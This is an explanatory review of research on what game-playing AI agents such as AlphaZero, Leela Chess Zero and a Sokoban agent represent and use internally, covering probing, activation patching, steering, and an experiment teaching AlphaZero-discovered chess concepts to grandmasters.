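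Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, compared games between checkpoints before seeing the other results. The 32,000-step checkpoint beat the 16,000-step one in all 100 games, which he attributed to a better grasp of piece values. Between the 32,000- and 64,000-step checkpoints, the main difference was in king safety. His descriptions broadly agree with the order in which the concepts gained weight, which makes it less likely that the probes were detecting something irrelevant to play.

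McGrath and colleagues hypothesize that AlphaZero learned good openings because it had learned about material and mobility. The timing alone can't establish this, since a rapidly improving network will get better at many things at once. The openings also varied more between training runs than the concepts did, so knowing the same concepts evidently doesn't determine every choice. After the moves of the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening, two training runs gave one reply a probability of more than 85%, and two others gave a different reply more than 88%. Players today consider the two replies equally good.

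### Search, play and the network in Hex

Probes show when information becomes readable, but a player might use a concept well before that. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) compared readability and use in an AlphaZero agent that plays Hex on a 9 × 9 board. Hex players take turns filling hexagonal cells and try to connect opposite edges of the board. The researchers chose nine patterns familiar to Hex players. In a bridge, for example, two pieces of one colour have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player can still connect the pieces by filling the other.

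The researchers generated 2,500 boards for each pattern, with and without it, and fitted probes at 21 checkpoints. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way. This kept the information but destroyed the pattern, and the probes did better on the real boards. For each useful pattern, they also built 100 boards on which the agent would lose unless it found the right reply. An agent that recognises a bridge but doesn't know how to use it would fail this behavioural test.

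The agent with tree search began to pass the tests before its policy could pass them alone. Play also started to improve before probe accuracy did, although both levelled off near the end of training. We would expect this order if the concept first arises through search, because the policy learns to match the search, and the concept should become readable in the activations as it does.

The evidence for that order isn't conclusive. The search depends on the network's own policy and value estimates, so the network may have contributed to the discovery. The correct reply had also begun to stand out from the other moves before the agent reliably chose it. A linear probe can miss a pattern that the network represents in a more complicated way, so the network may have learned the pattern earlier than the probe suggests.

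Patterns were easiest to read from the last layers if completing them would win the game at once, and from the middle layers if they were only useful later.

The agent did worst on dead cells, which can't affect the result whichever player fills them. At the end of training, it still wasted moves on them in about a quarter of the tests, and the probes for them were also less accurate. Lovering and colleagues note that the training rewards only winning, so a wasted move in a won game is not penalized. Self-play therefore gave the agent little reason to learn about dead cells, though a human teacher might explain them in an early lesson.

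### A network that learned from Stockfish

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about a different chess network. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it plays at grandmaster level without tree search. Its developers trained it on Stockfish's evaluations of positions rather than through self-play, so the study is only indirect evidence about agents like AlphaZero.

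Lomasov and colleagues probed four of the network's 18 layers for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a pawn protects a knight deep in enemy territory). In the early layers, the best probes reached about 85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, when guessing would give 50%. They concluded that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations".

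Lower probe accuracy is weak evidence that a network thinks in ways foreign to humans. Probes of AlphaZero also became less accurate for some concepts in later layers, and McGrath and colleagues suggested that the network had already used the information and discarded it, or had put it into a form that a linear probe can't read. A human player might likewise remember only who is ahead after counting the pieces.

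The probes' design may also explain part of the decline. The transformer processes the position and a candidate move as a sequence of 79 tokens, or units of text, and the two more accurate probes read only the activations for the move. One of the six concepts was the advance of a pawn on the a-, b- or c-file. The identity of the moving pawn is a strong clue to whether this concept applies, and it should be easiest to read near the input. The last layers have to turn the move into an evaluation, which no longer requires the move's name. The study reports no results for the raw input, an untrained network or shuffled labels, so it is unclear how much of the 85% accuracy is due to the network's training. A third probe read all the tokens, but its accuracy on standard positions was only 57% to 67%, too low to settle the matter.

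Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start, making memorised openings useless. Experts labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. With the best method, the accuracy of probes fitted on standard chess fell from 83.6% to 72.4% for knight outposts. They describe the overall drop as 10–20%, but across the six concepts and three probes, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6.

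They took the drop as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns. But they had fitted the probes on standard chess, so the probes may have depended on features that usually accompany an outpost in standard chess. With so few positions per concept, some of the smaller drops could also be due to chance. The network's play is better evidence for their view. Its rating is about 2,750 in standard chess and closer to an amateur's in Chess960, so much of its skill seems to depend on familiar positions.

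### Information that goes unused or unnoticed

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that information is available in the network. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that networks trained on language tasks can encode properties of sentences that the task doesn't require. A chess network might likewise represent isolated pawns as a by-product and never use that information to choose a move.

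*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap between what a chess network contained and how it played. The network, Maia-2, learned from human games to predict the moves of players at a given rating. The study used positions where it blundered at a low rating setting and found the best move at a high one. Probes for 172 concepts were about 96% accurate on average whatever the setting, so their scores alone would not have shown at which setting the network played badly. It chose the best move 14.4% of the time in the lowest rating band and 89.4% in the highest. In 93.6% of the positions, the low-rated choice failed to deal with at least one of the concepts, such as a threat to a piece.

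*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero and trained by self-play, sometimes has the solution to a puzzle in its middle layers but outputs a different move. To find out what information a network uses, researchers therefore have to change its activations and see whether its moves change.

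A probe also needs labels, so it can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. This matters most for the claim that some of AlphaZero's knowledge cannot be expressed, because a probe would miss any idea that chess players have not named. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* that studying the program through human concepts limits what people can discover in it. McGrath and colleagues made an initial attempt to work without labels by breaking each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns. Some patterns clearly tracked possible moves or threats, but the researchers could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

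## Whether the network uses what it contains

To find out whether a network uses the information a probe detects, researchers change its activations while it runs. These causal interventions include copying in activations from another game position (activation patching), setting some activations to zero (ablation) and pushing activations in a chosen direction (steering). Much of this work concerns Leela Chess Zero, whose network has a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can intervene on one square at a time.

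### Patching one square

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates patching with a puzzle that White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A human who plays the knight move for the right reason has already thought of the rook move. If the network does something similar, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of first move.

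The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on the real board and record the probability of the knight move.
2. Run it on an altered board, where the knight move is no longer good, and save the activations. Here the boards differ only at h6, which is on the same file as h4.
3. Run the real board again, but at one layer replace the activations for a single square, such as h4, with the saved ones. The later layers then compute as usual.
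4. Compare the new probability of the knight move with the original one.

The contents of h4 are the same on both boards, so any difference between the two sets of activations for h4 must come from what earlier layers computed about the rest of the position. If swapping the activations makes the knight move less likely, the network was using that information.

Researchers measure the change in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. If p falls from 60% to 20%, the log odds fall by ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 1.79. A fall from 6% to about 1% is roughly as large on this scale, although it is only five percentage points.

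In the example, patching has the largest effect at h6 in an early layer, at h4 in the middle layers and at g6 in the late layers. Information about the altered square seems to reach the rook's future square first and then the square of the move the network has to choose now.

The choice of altered board matters because, if the alteration simply let a pawn capture the knight, patching would mostly detect a reaction to an obvious threat. Jenner and colleagues therefore generated a few hundred alterations for each position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the right move to below 10% but hardly affected a much smaller, weaker network.

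### Evidence of look-ahead in Leela

Jenner and colleagues studied a Leela network with 15 layers and about 109 million weights. They ran it without tree search, so any look-ahead (working out future moves) had to happen inside the network. The network learned from games that an earlier Leela network had played against itself with search, so its skill comes from that network's self-play rather than its own.

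They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning move and a best line of at least three moves, counting both sides. They kept the roughly 22,500 puzzles in which the weak network gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of at most 10%, Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%, and the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. These are the positions where look-ahead is most likely and easiest to detect, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game.

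Patching gave the first evidence. Jenner and colleagues found that replacing the layer 10 activations for the third move's destination square (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would take 50% to 37%.

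Attention heads are the components of a transformer that carry information between squares. Each head computes a weight for every pair of squares, 4,096 in all, which sets how much one square's activations contribute to the other's. In one head in layer 12, the weight that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square was often unusually large. Setting that one weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

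Another 78 heads have weights that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If a rook is going to land on h4, the rook heads could carry information about what it would attack from there. Jenner and colleagues blocked information leaving the third move's square only in the heads for the piece that would land there. In 60% of the puzzles with longer lines, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This is hard to explain as a reaction to the current board, because the piece has not yet reached the square.

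The last piece of evidence is a probe that predicts the third move. It combines the activations h of two squares, and gives each square y the score

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_first) + c,

where "first" is the destination of the first move, U and V are tables of fitted weights, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. The square with the highest score is the predicted destination, and a similar formula finds where the piece comes from. The probe's accuracy reached 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. The selection of puzzles made such a high figure possible, because each puzzle had one best line and Leela solved all of them.

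It is unclear why patching the square of the opponent's reply did not have a comparable effect, though the replies may have been mostly obvious. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent replied on the same square as the first move, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles, so part of what Jenner and colleagues found may be a mechanism for handling sacrifices.

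### How far ahead and along how many lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer lines. Patching the square of the fifth move affected the choice of the first move in most groups of puzzles. The seventh move, the player's fourth, appears near the limit of the network's look-ahead. A probe could predict its square better than chance, but not well.

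The effects depended heavily on which squares the moves shared. They were strong when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player's next move went to a different square, and weak when the player's next move captured the piece the opponent had just moved. This held whether the pattern came at the start of a line or two moves later, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism for different distances into the future. The head in layer 12 mattered most in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in that layer mattered more in other lines.

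Jenner and colleagues followed only one line per puzzle. To find out whether the network compares lines, Cruz collected 609 positions in which Leela gave about equal probability to two first moves, each with its own continuation. Patching the square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other. We would expect this if the network compares the consequences of both moves.

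Probes also found the opponent's replies in the activations, but patching those squares showed no clear direct effect. The network may still use the replies, since patching one square at a time can miss information spread over several.

Cruz could not rule out that the network relies on sophisticated pattern matching rather than planning. It might have learned thousands of patterns that link a sacrifice on one square to a check from another, without stepping through the moves. In either case, information about a future move's square helps to determine the present move. But a plan can be stated as a short, complete reason, such as "The pawn has to take the knight, and then the rook gives mate", while thousands of overlapping patterns might have no short description.

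### Editing an agent's plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that had learned the game on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes. The agent has no tree search and no built-in simulator of the game. Its network runs its three layers three times before each step.

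The researchers thought the agent might store its plan square by square, so they looked for two concepts: the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. Probes that read only a square's 32 activations predicted both concepts far better than probes that read the raw board.

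The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when the first route was blocked. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the arrows matched its later actions more closely.

To see whether the agent follows these stored routes, Bush and colleagues edited them. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, of which the agent normally took the short one. The edit was a simple addition,

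g′ = g + w,

where g is the set of activations for a square and w is the concept vector that the probe had learned for one of the five values. The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In some levels the agent itself had to take the detour, and in others it had to push a box along it.

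| Layer edited | Agent's route: concept vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: concept vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size also diverted the agent fairly often, and their success varied widely from one set to the next. In the first layer, the concept vectors for boxes did modestly better than the random ones, and in the last layer the concept vectors for both kinds of route did much better. An edit that only disrupted the agent would be unlikely to make it finish the level by the intended detour, so the stored routes seem to guide its actions.

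The Sokoban agent learned by reinforcement without an opponent, so this isn't self-play, but the result helps in interpreting Leela. Leela's training targets came from tree search, and its look-ahead could be a compressed imitation of that search. The Sokoban agent had no search to imitate, so reward alone can lead an agent to form plans and follow them. But a Sokoban plan doesn't have to allow for an opponent's reply, and the levels don't become harder as the agent improves, so the study doesn't show that self-play produces such plans or that an agent trained by self-play represents what its opponent intends to do. The network's design may also have helped the agent plan, because it has a set of activations for each square and repeats its computation before every step.

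### Solutions that disappear before the output

Jenner and colleagues kept only the puzzles that Leela solved, while Sandmann and colleagues looked at puzzles it failed and asked whether the solution had been present at an earlier layer. They used the logit lens, which skips the later layers and passes the activations after a middle layer directly to the part of the network that produces the policy. This gives the policy the network would have if it stopped at that layer.

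The middle layers' policies were meaningful. When Sandmann and colleagues had them play each other, their Elo ratings rose from 993 after layer 5 to 1,117 after layer 11 and 1,670 after layer 13, the second-to-last layer. The complete network reached 2,268.

In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate in two moves, starting with a queen capture on f1. The capture has a probability of 88% at layer 12, 31% at layer 13 and 6% in the output. The network's most probable move is a queen retreat, which loses.

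Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", in which the right first move is the most probable one at some middle layer but not in the output. They included a puzzle only if the network gave each of the winning side's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. For comparison, the network solved 23,601 puzzles that passed the filters. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% have a solution that involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network prefers a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

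In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value estimate still gives a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network prefers. Before the move, the average estimate is a 21.6% chance of winning and a 36.3% chance of losing, so the network doesn't evaluate the original position as a win. After the right move, the estimated chance of winning rises to 75.6%.

The two estimates are compatible because a position's value depends on what the player is going to do in it. If the value estimate matches the policy, it should satisfy

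V(position) ≈ Σ π(m) × V(position after m),

where π(m) is the policy's probability for move m and the sum covers all legal moves. On the forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives an average winning chance of 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. A win that the player will probably miss adds little to the value of the position.

### Whether look-ahead found the lost solutions

The right move might have ranked first in a middle layer by luck. Early layers tend to favour captures, and 77.9% of the solutions are captures. In the puzzle with the queen capture, the winning move is already the most probable at the first layer, at 46%, ahead of several bad captures. A simple preference for captures could solve such a puzzle in some layers without any look-ahead.

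Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the earlier interventions on these puzzles. Patching the square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In the queen puzzle, setting the one weight in layer 12 to zero reduced the winning move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead was therefore still raising the probability of the winning move, even though the network preferred another move.

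One experiment tested whether the middle layers needed look-ahead to find the solution, using 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move was still ranked first at layer 13. Removing the weight displaced the right move in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% when the largest other weight in the same head was removed. The information can also travel by other paths, so 29.9% is a lower limit on the share of these puzzles that needed look-ahead. But the experiment doesn't show that the middle layers used look-ahead to find all 8,648 lost solutions.

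### Steering against safe play

The quiet moves in the output suggested that the last layers favour safety. Sandmann and colleagues measured this using Stockfish 8's scores for concepts such as king safety and threats. For each layer's policy, they calculated the average change in a score that its moves would bring about:

Δc = Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before)].

Suppose a policy gives a 70% probability to a quiet move that improves a safety score by 20 points and a 30% probability to a sacrifice that worsens it by 10. The average change in the score, Δc, is then 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. In ordinary positions, the later layers increasingly favoured moves that made the player's own king safer and reduced the opponent's threats.

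The researchers then calculated the direction of change in the activations that would most increase the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations at layer 13 the opposite way. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose the direction or strength of the push. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.5%, with 519 gained and 129 lost. Pushes in random directions helped much less.

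This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the failures. It is weaker evidence that steering only recovers solutions the network had already found, because steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved. A more aggressive network will do better on puzzles, where the winning move is often a sacrifice, and might do worse in a normal game. The steering direction also came from the network's output preferences, so its success doesn't show that the network stores a concept of "threat" resembling Stockfish's.

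When Sandmann and colleagues ran the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, the right move received 93.1% of the visits on average, so the training target would have favoured the solutions rather than the network's mistakes. They suggest that the network learned caution from ordinary positions, where it usually helps, and applies it to rare positions where it doesn't. The last layer adds about 600 Elo points even though it discards some winning moves, which supports this explanation.

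### Knowledge that an agent does not act on

Leela's knowledge of the solution to a forgotten puzzle still influences its policy, even though it doesn't decide the move. In the queen puzzle, removing the look-ahead makes the winning move less likely. A human player may likewise see a sacrifice, feel drawn to it and still play safe. But the human can mention the sacrifice afterwards, while Leela's network has no output for words, and its chosen move doesn't show that another move ranked higher in an earlier layer.

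If tacit knowledge has to guide action, information that a probe can detect but that affects no move wouldn't qualify, though the lost solutions might.

The answer also depends on whether the agent is the network or the whole program, because much of what the network fails to act on by itself does guide the program's play. Leela normally plays with tree search. In the forgotten puzzles, it found the right move 53.7% of the time when it could evaluate only eight positions, and 97.8% of the time with 800. Search succeeds because the value estimate is high once the winning move is on the board. The policy also matters, because it determines how soon the search tries that move. When the policy from layer 13 replaced the final one, Leela solved 75.3% of the puzzles with eight positions.

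### What has been shown to be used

The evidence differs between kinds of knowledge:

| Stored information | Agent | Evidence of use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's next move after the present one | Leela | Patching and ablation change the choice of move | Used, in selected tactical puzzles |
| The player's moves further ahead | Leela | Patching has effects that weaken with distance | Used in some kinds of line |
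| The opponent's replies | Leela | Patching shows no clear direct effect | Present |
| Routes for the agent and the boxes | Sokoban agent | Editing the routes redirects the agent | Used |
| Solutions to forgotten puzzles | Leela | Ablation makes the right move less likely | Used in at least some puzzles, but outweighed |
| Patterns such as the bridge | Hex agent | The agent plays the right replies, but nobody changed the activations | Present, and probably used |
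| Material, mobility and king safety | AlphaZero | Probes, and the timing of changes in play | Present |

The interventions have confirmed that networks use concrete information, such as the square where a rook will land or the route a box will take. There is weaker evidence that they use the general concepts found in chess textbooks, although it would be surprising if AlphaZero played so well without using anything like material or king safety. Researchers could test this for king safety by adding a probe's concept vector to AlphaZero's activations, as Bush and colleagues did with their agent, and checking whether the program then defended its king differently.

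## Extracting new chess ideas from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters

A probe can find only concepts that somebody has already named. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes a way to find concepts in AlphaZero without naming them first, and an experiment in which four of the world's best chess players tried to learn them. The experiment bears on a claim in *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017), which Responsible Intelligent Systems posted on a Utrecht University blog when AlphaGo Zero appeared. According to the post, everything the program had learned was implicit, and people could extract it only by playing against the program.

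### Finding a concept without naming it

Schut and colleagues began with positions that AlphaZero learned to handle late in its training. They selected positions from its games where two versions, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. The differences between the versions are probably subtle because they are so close in strength.

For each position, the tree search gives a chosen line, the continuation it rates best, and many worse lines, which have lower value estimates or fewer visits. The researchers assumed that the choice has a reason and that the reason corresponds to a direction in the activations. The chosen line might increase something, such as the activity of the player's pieces, or avoid increasing something, such as the danger of losing one. The researchers ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, because the choice between those may have been arbitrary.

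To find the direction, they solved this problem for one layer of the network:

minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

subject to v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t, j) for every t and j.

Here v is the concept vector, d is the number of activations in the layer, and z⁺(t) is the layer's activations after t moves of the chosen line. The activations z⁻(t, j) come from the same depth in a worse line that leaves the chosen one at move j. For concepts that the chosen line avoids, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum pushes most of v's entries to zero, as the penalty did in McGrath and colleagues' probes, leaving only those needed to separate the lines.

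A vector of zeros solves the problem as written but is useless, so in practice the chosen line has to score higher by some margin. Suppose a layer has three activations, the margin is 1, and we compare the lines at two moments. At the first, the activations in the chosen line exceed those in the worse line by 2, 3 and 0. At the second, the differences are 2, −1 and 4. The solution is v = (0.5, 0, 0), which gives a score difference of exactly 1 at both moments. Any other vector that meets both conditions has a larger sum of absolute values.

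A real layer can have thousands of activations, and a single position supplies few inequalities, so a direction can easily separate the lines by coincidence. Other directions will represent concepts that every chess player knows. Most of the work is therefore discarding candidates.

### Teaching a weaker network

If a vector represents a general idea, the same inequalities should hold in other positions. Schut and colleagues searched for such positions and called them prototypes. In one, White's queen and rooks are aimed at Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero moves its queen back to c1 and regroups its pieces on the other side of the board. This gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

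The researchers then tested whether the prototypes could teach the idea to another player, starting with an old checkpoint of AlphaZero. The student was the latest checkpoint that chose the same move as the final network in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it to match the final network's policy on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. The student received only positions and move probabilities, not the concept vector.

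For comparison, the researchers trained the same checkpoint on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again with the final network's policy as the target. Students trained on prototypes improved much more. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student reached a level on the concept that would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play training. Students trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions, so some of what they learned was not specific to one concept.

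This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. It is demanding because a concept must improve play in positions the student has not seen.

### Checking that the concepts are new

The last filter compares AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. Schut and colleagues ran positions from both through AlphaZero's network and worked out the main directions in which the activations varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k of these directions:

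novelty = (error with k directions from human games) − (error with k directions from AlphaZero's games),

where each error is the squared distance between the concept vector and the best possible reconstruction. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed a further 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would survive the teaching test and 17 or 18 would survive both.

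Schut and colleagues also counted how many independent directions each set of games covers. In the last layer of the network's main part, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games covered 7,857, although the boards were about equally varied (728 for AlphaZero and 730 for humans). They took this as evidence that AlphaZero's play contains ideas missing from human play.

Both measures are indirect. An extra direction in the activations may not represent an idea, and grandmasters know more than their recorded games show. An idea that players understand but rarely get a chance to use could pass the novelty filter.

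### Three phases with four grandmasters

The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world title holders. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The published scores are anonymous.

In the first phase, each grandmaster tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, the grandmasters saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's move and the lines its search had calculated. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept, and did not explain any move in words.

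The preprint, by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, reports the scores as percentages, and the later journal version gives the counts:

| Grandmaster | First phase | Third phase | Percentages in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 0% to 42% |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 33% to 58% |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 25% to 42% |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 38% to 44% |

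The grandmasters solved a total of 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. The 15 in the last row may be a misprint for 16, since four concepts with four puzzles each make 16. The preprint gives the score as 44%, which matches 7 of 16, whereas 7 of 15 would be 47%. The journal version also gives this player's improvement as 6 percentage points, which fits only 16. Either way, the fourth grandmaster solved just one more puzzle after the lesson.

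Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and Schut and colleagues call it statistically significant. The standard error looks too small, because the usual calculation across the 13 concepts would give at least 0.32 for eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles. The gain is probably still more than chance, but not by a wide margin. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur about 11% of the time.

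### One concept learned and one missed

In one of the first-phase puzzles, a grandmaster wanted to play 9.Be3, moving a bishop to e3 on White's ninth move. This natural move develops a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero plays the bishop to g5 instead. Black chases it away with a pawn, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen. White seems to have gained nothing, and Black's pawn is now on h6 instead of h7.

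The pawn's new position matters four moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop in AlphaZero's main line. By the usual count, White trades 9 points for 6, and doesn't get an immediate checkmate or win the material back. But White has the better game because Black's king is exposed with the pawn on h6, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is still on h7.

The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept in the first phase and two of the four new ones in the third. Schut and colleagues report in the preprint that the solutions were 24.Bb3 and 22...Bc6, both quiet bishop moves.

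With another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move, the pawn advance 33.g4, in a first-phase puzzle before the lesson, but missed a different pawn advance, 18.a4, in a third-phase puzzle after it. Schut and colleagues say that overthinking, uneven difficulty and concepts that are hard to teach may have affected the results.

### Whether the lesson caused the improvement

The experiment with grandmasters had no control group. The researchers also trained the weaker network on random positions, which served as a control, but no grandmaster studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. The players might have improved simply because they had spent hours on unusual positions and learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that top players search for surprising ideas all the time, so such priming should affect them less than it would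 affect weaker players. That is plausible, but a comparison would have been more convincing. They could have tested a concept in the first and third phases without teaching it in the second.

The puzzles also differed between the phases. The researchers assigned them at random, which prevents systematic bias, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one phase's set could still have been easier by chance. Each grandmaster also had different concepts, so comparing players cannot average out these differences.

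A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move. When another move is nearly as good, a higher score could mean that the player got better at predicting AlphaZero but not much better at chess. The two abilities overlap heavily, since AlphaZero is far stronger than any human, but the experiment did not test whether the grandmasters played better afterwards.

The Lichess post raises a different doubt, which is that the grandmaster in the bishop puzzle may have had the concept but calculated less well than AlphaZero, or found it hard to weigh several known ideas against one another. Grandmasters know well that one can provoke a pawn into weakening the king's position, and Schut and colleagues agree that this idea isn't new. The player may instead have missed the queen sacrifice at the end of the line.

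Weaker calculation could explain why the grandmasters missed so many moves at first, but not why they missed fewer later, unless the later puzzles happened to need less calculation. The examples may have taught them which moves were worth calculating. A player who has seen AlphaZero give up a queen for a lasting advantage may look one move further before rejecting a similar sacrifice. That would be learning, though more modest than acquiring an idea no human had had before.

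Schut and colleagues give a similar explanation. They suspect that human players have fixed habits about which ideas apply in which positions, while AlphaZero gives less weight to material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. They use "superhuman knowledge" to mean both knowledge that people lack and new ways of reasoning with familiar knowledge. The evidence is stronger for new ways of reasoning. They call the human study a proof of concept, which is the most that a sample of four grandmasters can support.

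### Passing on an idea by example

If the grandmasters did learn something specific to the concepts, they learned it from AlphaZero without anyone, including the researchers, putting it into words. They watched good play and then tried it themselves. So an agent that cannot report its knowledge may still be able to pass it on, and the claim that people can learn from such a program only by playing against it is too strong.

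That doesn't make the knowledge inexpressible, because the grandmasters could say sensible things about AlphaZero's moves once they had seen them. In another puzzle for the same concept as the bishop move, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2. The grandmaster explained that this stops a knight from reaching e4, protects f4 and puts the queen on a better square if White later advances the b-pawn. The player added that this advance is "not natural", since the pawn stands in front of White's own king.

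These reasons explain one move, but it is harder to say what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the position of White's pieces. That description fits thousands of ordinary moves, and nobody could use it to find the bishop move. They also measured how the concept relates to ones that already have names and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces, but these links narrow the concept down only a little. They admit that their explanations may not fully capture the concepts.

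They add that any description will make a new idea sound like an old one, because its words come from existing ideas. A new concept might need a new word. Chess players have coined words before, such as "fork" and "pin", which are useful because a beginner can learn them from a sentence and two or three examples. The study leaves open whether AlphaZero's concepts could get similar names. To find out, researchers could give one group of players the examples and another group the best available description, then compare their scores. If the description worked about as well as the examples, the concepts would be expressible in words.

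### What professional Go players have learned from AI

There is much more evidence from Go, because professionals have trained with superhuman programs for years. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021) analysed 750,990 moves from 25,033 games by 1,242 professionals. They measured the quality of a move by how much it changed the player's chance of winning, and found that moves improved significantly after a strong Go program became publicly available.

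*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023) found that Go players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier. Scientific American reports that new moves were worse than familiar ones on average before AlphaGo's victories and better afterwards. But in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), a competitive Go player who blogs as TuesdayBornWhale argues that the study's own figures suggest a minimal effect on human performance.

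Neither study can show whether the players understood their new moves, because both analysed only moves, not explanations. A better test would resemble the sugar factory experiment in which learners wrote instructions for novices. A professional who understands a move borrowed from a program should be able to tell a student when it works.

Michelle Kim's *AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (2026), a feature for MIT Technology Review, reports that Go players train to reproduce AI's moves as closely as they can, even when they don't understand the reasons for them. Even top professionals find some of the moves hard to explain, and one said, "It seems like it's thinking in a higher dimension." But players don't copy every move. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, matches AI's choice a little over 37% of the time, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way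 Go players think*.

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo, an open-source Go program that many professionals use for training. Shin received a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, and won two games to one. The match illustrates both the value and the limits of memorised moves.

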